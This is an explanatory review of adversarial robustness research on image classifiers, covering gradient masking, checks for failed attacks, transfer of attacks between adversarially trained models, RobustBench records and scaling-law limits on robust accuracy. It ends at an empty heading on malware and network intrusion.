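Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack are a natural check for gradient masking, but a little randomness can make them fail. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and at a tiny learning rate.

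The combined network kept its clean accuracy and lost only a few points under 50-step PGD with five restarts. It was fully differentiable, and its front end had a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients flow. Yet a variant of BPDA made it misclassify nearly every image.

Square Attack could partly break a single network of this kind. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three of them and picked one at random for every query. Square Attack keeps a change when the model's output gets worse, but with a random ensemble the output may change only because a different network was picked. AutoAttack's version for randomised models doesn't help, because it contains only gradient attacks, and averaging the three networks' misleading gradients still gives a misleading gradient.

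These ensembles scored close to the best published defences on AutoAttack, but adaptive attacks reduced their accuracy to almost zero. A CIFAR-10 ensemble with an adversarially trained classifier behind the front end scored 90.8% on AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. RobustBench's leaderboard doesn't accept randomised models like these. But researchers who run AutoAttack themselves are protected only by a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss. A network can also become random by accident if someone leaves it in training mode with dropout (random switching-off of signals) still active.

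### Three recent arguments about masking

Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked four object detectors built from spiking neural networks, whose units communicate through on-off pulses. On one detector, ten-step PGD at 8/255 lowered the accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042 but removed only 29% of the detections, so the detector kept reporting objects that weren't there. A stronger attack, APGD with 100 steps, removed 89% of the detections but left the accuracy score slightly higher than PGD did, at 0.056.

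Kang and Baek reject masking as an explanation, partly because transferred adversarial examples had almost no effect, but the failure of a weak black-box attack doesn't rule out masking. They also found that longer attacks removed more detections, which is better evidence that the gradients carry some information. Because the attack targeted the detector's total confidence rather than its accuracy, a stronger attack can remove more detections and still leave a higher accuracy score.

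Other results suggest that the short attack was failing at its goal. It removed 75% of detections at a budget of 2/255, 72% at 4/255 and only 29% at 8/255, even though the largest budget allows every alteration that the smallest does. The number of detections above a threshold isn't quite the same measure as total confidence, but the reversal is large. Spiking units fire at a threshold, so training them requires an artificial gradient, and attacks that use approximate gradients often need extra steps. The detector clearly lost accuracy, but Kang and Baek's further claim that the surviving false detections are a property of this kind of network needs support from stronger attacks. They acknowledge that they didn't run query-based attacks or the full AutoAttack.

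In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network guesses a label, partly at random, and gets a reward if the guess is right. The table compares these classifiers with ordinarily trained ones on CIFAR-10, under 250-step PGD attacks with ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 7 | Transferred examples, ε = 7 |
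|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 17.6% | 5.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 69.1% | 55.8% | 8.3% |

The largest budget allows a typical change of about 32/255 per pixel value. Making the budget 14 times larger lowers the second network's accuracy by only 15 points, which matches the fifth sign on the checklist. Adversarial examples from an ordinarily trained network reduce its accuracy to 8.3%, which matches the second sign. Under ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255, its advantage over ordinary training almost disappears, with 15.8% accuracy against 13.4%.

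Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their method only makes adversarial examples harder to find. They attribute its success to unstable gradient directions, which Li and colleagues treat as evidence of masking. They still present the disrupted gradients as a useful layer of defence to combine with adversarial training. A network that combined the two scored higher on AutoAttack than one with adversarial training alone. But it also masks its gradients, since its accuracy was 46.9% on PGD examples made with its own gradients and only 22.6% on examples made with another network. Its AutoAttack score may therefore be too high as well.

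Kernel machines classify an image by its similarity to each training image. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested them for gradient masking in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, using SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from how the loss changes when the image is randomly altered. For models based on the Laplacian kernel and random features, a faster approximation, SPSA lowered accuracy further than the white-box attacks did, which shows masking. For the Gaussian version, SPSA was weaker than PGD. They conclude that no masking occurs there, but that doesn't follow, for the same reason as before.

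Both attacks also use cross-entropy, so if that loss is flat around an image, neither true nor estimated gradients can guide the search. A margin loss would be a useful extra check, particularly for the most striking result. At a budget of 40/255 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy without any adversarial training, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. The kernel machine may be that robust, but the fact that SPSA was the weaker attack doesn't prove it.

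### Monitoring the attack for faults

A tester can look for known faults in an attack while it runs, as well as comparing final accuracies. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six indicators of such faults and suggests a repair for each.

| Fault | The indicator triggers when | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
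| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance | Average the gradients |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later point that fails | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the real one | A closer stand-in or a better loss |
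| Unreachable misclassification | The attack fails even with no budget | A different loss |

Silent success is purely a programming fault. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most popular Python attack libraries. It affected 33% of the images in a test of one defence based on random image transformations.

They applied the indicators to seven defences that other researchers had already shown to be weak, using 100 test images each. Every original attack triggered at least one indicator. The defences' accuracy ranged from 32% to 95% under the original attacks and from 0% to 9% under the repaired ones. An adversarially trained network kept 48% accuracy and triggered no indicators.

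Neither the DLR loss nor cross-entropy is safe to use alone in an attack. DLR was much weaker in one of the seven cases, which is relevant to kernel machines because the model used a Gaussian-type kernel. This kernel gives low scores to any image unlike the training data, so all the scores became nearly equal. That disrupted the DLR loss, and attacks using it left the model with 20% accuracy, while attacks using cross-entropy left it with 2%.

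The indicators can also raise an alarm that is hard to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more recent robust models, and on each one the attack without a budget failed for at least two of ten images. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. The failures show that the search can get stuck far from the original image, but not that it gets stuck within 8/255, and they didn't produce a stronger attack that lowered the scores. They also state that a run with no alarms doesn't prove robustness, just as software that passes its tests may still contain bugs.

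RobustBench uses a simpler check, which flags a model when Square Attack reduces its accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. This would catch the unstable TRADES run, but not a model on which both kinds of attack fail.

### Planting adversarial examples

A failed attack is more informative if the tester knows that an adversarial example exists. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) altered the defended network so that every tested image has one.

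1. Draw some random points well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
2. Pass all of them through the network, except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to answer "0" for the image and the inner points, and "1" for the points at the edge. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the original network's.
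5. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every point at the edge is now an adversarial example, because it lies within the budget and the network classifies it differently from the original image. An adequate attack should therefore succeed every time. The rest of the network is unchanged, so anything in it that makes gradients misleading can still do so.

The tester also runs a random search with about as many tries as the attack gets. If the attack succeeds on 95 of 100 images and the random search on 90, the test was too easy to reveal much. If the random search succeeds on 5 and the attack on 40, the attack is finding adversarial examples that the random search misses, but it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

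For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two with stronger attacks, which passed the test.

If a defence detects and rejects adversarial examples, an attack must pass two versions of the test. In the first, it must find planted examples that the detector misses. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this version by luck if the detector rarely reacts to the modified task, so the second version requires the attack to find planted examples that the detector does flag.

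Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient, since the real adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. The modified network also has only two classes, so the test can't reveal the weakness of cross-entropy loss with three or more classes. An attack could therefore pass and still fail on the original network, so the tester should try several loss functions there too.

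## Do adversarially trained models produce attacks that transfer better?

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool, but attacks built on that network may also transfer better to other networks. Two recent studies of ImageNet classifiers both conclude that robust networks share weaknesses, but attacks transferred from one robust network to another caused errors on 87% of images in one study and about 6% in the other.

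### Thirty-six architectures, trained both ways

Awad and colleagues prepared two versions of each of 36 architectures, one with standard pretrained weights and one that they trained adversarially, using free training with a budget of 2/255. To test transfer, they used both versions of four small architectures as sources and both versions of eight larger ones as targets. They attacked 2,000 images at a budget of 16/255 with MIG (momentum integrated gradients), which averages the gradients at a series of images between a black image and the current image, then adds momentum.

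The table gives averages over 32 pairs of networks. The last column divides the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy.

| Source and target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Standard to robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust to standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Standard to standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |

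Against robust targets, attacks from robust source models transferred better than attacks from standard ones in every pair. They left the targets with at most 27.8% accuracy, while attacks from standard sources left them with at least 38.9%. Against standard targets, robust sources had a much smaller advantage, and standard sources did better when the source and target were closely related. For example, attacks from a standard DenseNet121 reduced the standard DenseNet201's accuracy to 8.5%, while attacks from a robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%.

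Awad and colleagues attribute the pattern to the image features each network uses. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. An attack on features that many networks use should transfer widely. The evidence for this explanation is only a few example images, though. Architecture also affects transfer between robust networks. Attacks from one convolutional network to another left the target with 9.0% accuracy, while attacks from convolutional networks to a vision transformer left it with 19.3%.

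The attack budget, 16/255, was also eight times the training budget. A white-box PGD attack at 5/255 was enough to reduce each of the 36 robust networks to less than 13% accuracy, so the targets had almost no robustness left to test at 16/255.

### A stricter test

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the transfer benchmark described earlier) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that large perturbation budgets overstate transfer, because a strong distortion can lower many networks' accuracy even if they share no particular weakness. They therefore used a main budget of 4/255 and 500 images that every network compared classified correctly. They also paired standard and robust networks of the same architecture, and ran targeted attacks as a harder test. They attacked classifiers with ordinary ten-step PGD, so any transfer could not be due to a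 method designed to produce it.

The table shows success rates between four robust networks from RobustBench. Entries where the source and target are the same network are white-box results.

| Source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

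The average over the twelve transfers is 5.8%. OPS, the strongest of the specialised transfer attacks they tried on standard networks, averaged 5.9%.

The ResNet-50 column has the clearest evidence of shared weaknesses. Attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 2 of 500 images (0.4%). Attacks made on the three robust models with different architectures fooled it on 34 to 37 images, so similar training mattered more here than similar architecture.

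A low transfer rate may only mean that the target is hard to fool by any route. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the target's white-box rate:

normalised success = transfer success / white-box success on the target

For Swin-B attacking ViT-B, this ratio is 13.6/42.0, or 32%. The average over the twelve pairs is 18%, compared with about 1% when the standard ResNet-50 attacks the robust ResNet-50.

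The normalised success ratio depends on how strong the white-box attack is. When attacks crafted on ConvNeXt-B are transferred to ResNet-50, the ratio is 21% with PGD and 66% with OPS. Most of the difference arises because OPS is a much weaker white-box attack on ResNet-50, succeeding on 13.4% of images, compared with 32.2% for PGD.

### Maps of shared sensitivity

Wang and colleagues also compared the networks' input gradients. Their adversarial sensitivity map replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1 according to its sign, or with 0 if its absolute value is at most 0.00001. They measured the similarity of two networks by the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. For example, the maps (+1, 0, −1, 0) and (+1, +1, −1, 0) have a cosine of 2/√6, or about 0.82.

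The similarity was close to zero between standard networks and between standard and robust ones, but positive for every pair of robust networks. The nonzero entries in the robust networks' maps were concentrated on the main object in the image. This fits the transfer results, though four robust networks are a small sample. The fixed threshold is also a weakness, because rescaling a network's logits can change its map without changing its predicted classes.

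### Why the results differ so much

Wang and colleagues repeated their robust-to-robust test at 16/255, which makes it possible to separate some of the causes.

| Study | Budget | Attack | Images counted | Robust-to-robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | 16/255 | MIG | All | 87% |
| Awad and colleagues | 16/255 | MIG | Initially correct | At least 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | OPS | Initially correct | 48.5% |
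| Wang and colleagues | 16/255 | PGD | Initially correct | 37.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | OPS | Initially correct | 5.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 4/255 | PGD | Initially correct | 5.8% |

The budget has the largest effect, at 31 points for PGD and 43 for OPS. Leaving out images the target already got wrong accounts for about seven points. PGD and OPS differ by 11 points at the large budget and by almost nothing at the small one.

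The two studies' results therefore differ by more than 30 points even at 16/255. MIG may transfer better than OPS, but Awad's targets were also much weaker. White-box PGD at 4/255 made Awad's eight robust targets misclassify about three quarters of the images they had classified correctly, while it fooled Wang's four robust networks on 14% to 42% of images.

Robust networks therefore still share weaknesses under the stricter test, but the effect is much smaller. Distortion can't explain all of Awad's result, because attacks from standard sources used the same 16/255 budget and did far less damage to the robust targets. However, the stricter test doesn't support the impression that robust networks are unusually exposed to one another. At 4/255, OPS transferred from a standard ResNet-50 to other standard networks 14.3% of the time, more than twice its average between robust ones.

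### Robust sources against standard targets

Awad's finding that robust source models also work better against *standard* targets conflicts with several earlier results. In Mądry's 2017 CIFAR-10 tests at 8/255, a standard wide network had 79.7% accuracy on PGD examples from a robust wide network, but 0.0% on examples from a second standard wide network. On ImageNet at 4/255, Djilani and colleagues found that switching to robust sources lowered attack success against a standard ResNet-50 by an average of 35 points.

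Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran the largest comparison, with nine attacks and 181 networks, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They found that attackers usually do best when the source and target models are both robust or both standard. The table shows how many percentage points one of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM, added to the targets' error rates. The perturbation budgets were 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

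| Source | CIFAR-10, standard targets | CIFAR-10, robust targets | ImageNet, standard targets | ImageNet, robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 3.4 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Robust | 23.8 | 17.2 | 10.6 | 8.1 |

The budget may explain much of the conflict. Suppose that reversing a shape in an image takes a change of 10/255, and reversing a faint texture takes 2/255. A robust source doesn't rely on faint textures, so its attack targets the shape. At 4/255 the attack is too small to reverse the shape and no target changes its answer, but at 16/255 it affects every target that uses the shape. A standard source's attack can reverse the texture at either budget, but it fools only targets that rely on the same texture.

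Wang's results fit this account. At 4/255, PGD examples from the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard one on only 5.6% of images. At 16/255, examples from a robust Swin-B fooled four standard networks on 78.5% of images on average, while examples from a standard ResNet-50 fooled three others on 6.2%. The Swin-B and the standard ResNet-50 also differ in architecture, so training may not explain the whole difference.

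### A little robustness

The amount of adversarial training also affects transfer. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50 networks trained with different ℓ2 budgets. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives their success rates against three standard targets, including CLIP, which learns from images paired with text.

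| Source's training budget | VGG16 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Adversarially training the source model with a tiny budget of 0.1 nearly doubled success against VGG16 and made attacks on the transformers practical. Success fell again for much more robust sources. Springer and colleagues suggest that these networks don't use many of the small features that standard networks use, so attacks built on them don't change those features. The same group's *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had found a large gain for targeted attacks but only a slight one for untargeted attacks.

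Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, attribute the peak in transfer to a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the source's loss surface smoother, so its gradient changes less from point to point, which helps transfer. It also makes the source's gradients less similar to those of a standard target, which hurts transfer. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity when the perturbation budget used in training is small, but not when it is large.

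For adversarially trained targets, Springer and colleagues found that success kept rising as the source became more robust, with no such peak in the range they tested.

Awad's source models are hard to place on this scale. Their training budget was 2/255 per value, and changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by that much gives an ℓ2 distance of about 3, thirty times the best budget for convolutional targets. This comparison is only rough, because training with a per-value budget doesn't produce the same network as training with an ℓ2 budget.

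### Choosing sources for a test

A transfer test of an adversarially trained model should include at least one adversarially trained source model. Fenaux and colleagues tried nine attacks on robust CIFAR-10 networks, and the largest increase in error rate was 4.6 points with only standard sources and 17.2 points with a robust source. On ImageNet, Djilani and colleagues raised one attack's success rate against a robust Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2% by changing the source model.

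The source model probably doesn't have to be the most robust one available. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten robust CIFAR-10 source models and found no consistent link between a model's robustness and how well its attacks transferred to other robust networks. Correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and a comparison of only ten models could have missed a moderate effect.

Some attacks also undo the benefit of a robust source. LGV, for example, retrains the source model, which probably removes much of its robustness. LGV caused a 92% error rate in standard CIFAR-10 networks even when it started from a robust source, but against robust networks it did worse than several other attacks.

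Testers should also include a standard source model, especially when the defence combines a robust network with a standard one. They should count an image as robust only if the adversarial examples from every source model fail.

### Relying on a private model

Keeping a model's weights secret offers less protection when models share weaknesses. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could target a private model by using a public robust one as a stand-in, and that randomly switching between similar defences may not help. Awad and colleagues describe a risk to the whole "ecosystem", since each published robust model may help attackers against others. They propose that developers also test how well attacks computed on a new model transfer to other models. Djilani and colleagues checked the 20 leading ImageNet defences on RobustBench and found that none of their developers had considered this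 risk.

Keeping a robust classifier secret still makes attacks at 4/255 much less successful. Wang's transfer attacks succeeded on 1.4% to 13.6% of images, compared with 14.2% to 42.0% for white-box attacks. Each transfer attack used only one source model and no queries to the target, so a real attacker might do better.

Wang's evidence is stronger for purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Attacks computed through one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight other purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. But Wang and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 classifier throughout to isolate the purifier's effect, so the attacker knew the target's classifier exactly. The attack would be weaker against a company that also kept its classifier secret.

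Fenaux and colleagues asked whether a company should reveal that its model is defended. They treated this as a game in which the attacker picks a standard or robust source model and the company picks a standard or robust model to use. Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but by at most 1.04 percentage points. To gain 0.34 points against VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the company would have to use an undefended model 21.5% of the time.

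Even that gain comes from the undefended models' better clean accuracy. With one kind of source, the attack adds 33.9 points of error to the undefended models and 1.7 to the robust model. With the other, it adds 10.6 and 8.1. The robust model is better by this measure in both cases, so the company has no reason to switch.

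## How robust are the best models now, and what does it cost?

The best CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard misclassifies about 6% of test images without an attack and another 18% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined the leaderboard in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024. The table gives the top entry for each dataset, and the size of WRN-94-16 is an estimate based on shallower versions.

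| Dataset and budget | Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 75.1% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.8% | 62.1% | 59.6% |

All three records come from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who edited adversarially trained networks without retraining them. For each channel inside the network, they measured the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the signal over the training images. The edited network then replaces any signal a close to the mean with the mean itself:

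a_out = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise

Small variations around the mean should carry little information about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. If μ is 0 and the threshold ασ is 0.2, moving a signal from 0.05 to 0.15 no longer changes the output, but moving it from 0.15 to 0.25 now changes the output by 0.25. The gradient is zero inside the blocked range, which is a known cause of gradient masking, so AutoAttack alone can't establish that the gains of 1.6 to 2.6 points are real.

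The leaderboard also omits a higher ImageNet result. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a vision transformer, ViT-g/14, with 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy. It has about a billion weights, five times as many as Swin-L, and its developers trained it on a huge collection of web images.

### Progress since 2017

The next table follows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. RobustBench is the source for the 2019 network.

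| Year of network | Network | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry's wide network | None | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Extra photographs | 65.9% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | Synthetic images | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million synthetic images | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same, edited with MeanSparse | 300 million synthetic images | 75.3% |

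Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first three years and by 9 points in the next four. Progress on ImageNet came later. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.6% with a Swin-B network trained for ten epochs. The survey lists another Swin-B, trained for 300 epochs, at 56.2%, so longer training and better recipes may explain much of the later gain.

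### A scaling law with a ceiling

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether more computation could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, and nearly all appeared only once in training. All runs used the TRADES loss with ten attack steps.

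They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combines the losses on clean and attacked images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E′ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B′ and E′ depend on the quality of the synthetic images, measured by their Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance from real images that is zero for a perfect match. The fitted E′ was 0.56 for one generator with an FID of 1.76, and it would be 0.48 with perfect synthetic images.

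Training took about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations. According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. Ten times the computation would go into a network 3.0 times as large and a dataset 3.3 times as large.

This advice worked at the scales Bartoldson and colleagues could test. A network with 79 million weights reached 71.6% using the same training computation as the previous record network, which had 267 million weights and reached 70.7%. A larger training run produced the 73.7% network.

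The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% at much larger scales, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. The 73.7% network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The predicted ceiling is much less certain than the advice on network size. The largest run behind the fit used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the 10³⁰ figure is an extrapolation by a factor of four billion. Bartoldson and colleagues got a similar floor of 0.52 from a second formula, but both formulas rely on largely the same runs. The fit also describes only wide ResNets trained in one way, and a different architecture or training method could have a different floor.

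### Attacked images that people misread

The min-max objective assumes that an allowed alteration never changes an image's correct label. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified each attacked image and later its clean version. They were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

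If people correctly classified every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. This is close to the ceiling in the scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the match as support for it. But the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted and includes mistakes people would also have made on the clean images, so the match may be partly luck.

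An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of those, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because the attack had produced a recognisable animal of another class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. Leaving out all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate of human accuracy to 96.5%.

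Three raters from one team are a small sample, but the finding changes how to read the leaderboard, because a perfect score at 8/255 would require giving some images their original label when they no longer match it. These invalid images account for only about a quarter of the network's errors, though.

### Studies since the scaling law

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked for a geometric reason for the remaining errors. They started from random noise and changed it by gradient ascent until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and measured how varied the resulting images were, using the participation ratio

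d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the images along one direction. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions and is zero in all others, d equals k. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. The network therefore confidently assigns enormous numbers of images to "cat" that no person would.

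Across 18 networks, those whose classes had lower dimensions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust remained far from the human range. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class that fills nearly the whole space of images must lie close to every image. In their simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to the class falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension grows. But an alteration within 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, so the model doesn't explain attacks that small.

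The correlation is also weaker evidence of causation than it seems. Each search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a fragile network needs only a small change to become confident, the final images will be almost as varied as the noise. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects the network's fragility.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used visible changes, such as geometric masks, added objects and artistic styles, chosen without access to the models. Their fitted line for the average attack success rate, in percent, is

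success = 55.5 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

Going from the smallest dataset to the largest lowers the predicted rate from 36% to 23%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. These effects overlap because larger models usually had more data. Data quality also mattered, since DINOv2-G had the lowest rate, 10.3%, although some other models trained on about 155 times as many images. The study doesn't test the 90% ceiling because it didn't search for worst-case alterations within a budget.

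### The cost in accuracy and computation

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving a standard model's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 RobustBench models. The table gives their average gap in clean accuracy, in percentage points, to the most accurate standard model and to standard models of the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to best standard model | Gap to same architecture |
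|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column better measures how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best standard models often have newer designs or more data. It uses only exact architecture matches. Bunzel also reports averages that substitute similar architectures for missing ones, which gives a gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100. That figure looks too high, because the stated gap of 20.2 points for the top CIFAR-100 network implies a standard accuracy of 95.3%, which is the substitute architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

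The exact matches are also imperfect, because many robust networks train on extra or synthetic images that the standard ones didn't have, which would make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is. The best robust models also have smaller gaps than these averages. The top CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points behind the best standard model, and the top ImageNet network is 12.2 points behind.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Larger networks also need more computation to run, but developers can use a smaller network if they train it on more images. According to the scaling law, a network half the recommended size can reach the same loss this way with about 10% more training computation.

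### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

As Bunzel recounts, Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the conflict between accuracy and robustness would remain even with ideal training. In a small example, an input has one sturdy value, +1 or −1, which matches the label 90% of the time, and 400 faint values, each equal to 0.1 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

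| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The average of the faint values | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| The sturdy value | 90% | 90% |

An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can make the faint values look exactly like those of the opposite class. A classifier needs these values to exceed 90% accuracy on clean inputs, but if it uses them, it can't keep 90% accuracy under attack. More training data wouldn't help, because the classifier's designer in this example already knows the exact statistics.

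Other researchers reply that much of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy seen in practice comes from limited data and imperfect methods. The CIFAR-10 records support this. Between 2017 and 2024, robust accuracy rose from 44.0% to 73.7%, and clean accuracy also rose, from 87.1% to 93.7%. Since later networks avoided some of the earlier losses, an inherent limit can't explain them. But a developer with a fixed network and dataset still has to choose between higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy, as the TRADES results for different values of β showed.

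Another reply, which Bunzel also cites, is that the conflict depends on how researchers define robustness. Under the usual definition, a classifier counts as robust if it still answers "horse" after an allowed alteration turns a horse into what people see as a dog. That classifier would be wrong about a real photograph of a dog that looked the same. The invalid images show that such cases exist at 8/255, but not how much of the remaining accuracy gap comes from these cases.

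### Changes outside the training budget

Leaderboard scores cover only one kind of change. The survey's ImageNet table also gives the accuracy of networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks when they face ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. ℓ1 attacks limit the sum of all the pixel changes.

| Network | Weights | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
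| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-S are similar in size and have almost the same ℓ∞ accuracy, but ViT-S is far more robust to the other two kinds of change. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that replacing a network's first layer with a short stack of convolutions improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more for attacks not used in training.

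Robustness to small changes across the whole image gives little protection against large changes to a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who can change 20 of the 1,024 pixels by any amount. One ℓ∞-trained transformer's accuracy fell to 7.4%, while a PreActResNet-18 trained against such sparse changes kept 31.9%.

A model's average robustness over several kinds of attack can be much higher than its robustness to the worst one. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy averages 40.6% over the three norms in the table, but an attacker who chooses the norm can reduce it to 21.2% or lower. Talluri found a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness in leading CIFAR-10 models. He also describes MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, the models did worse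 than random guessing.

Training on visible changes can produce robustness that is just as specific. When Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered with coloured geometric masks, the networks became more robust to new mask shapes but not to new colours.

### Malware and network intrusion

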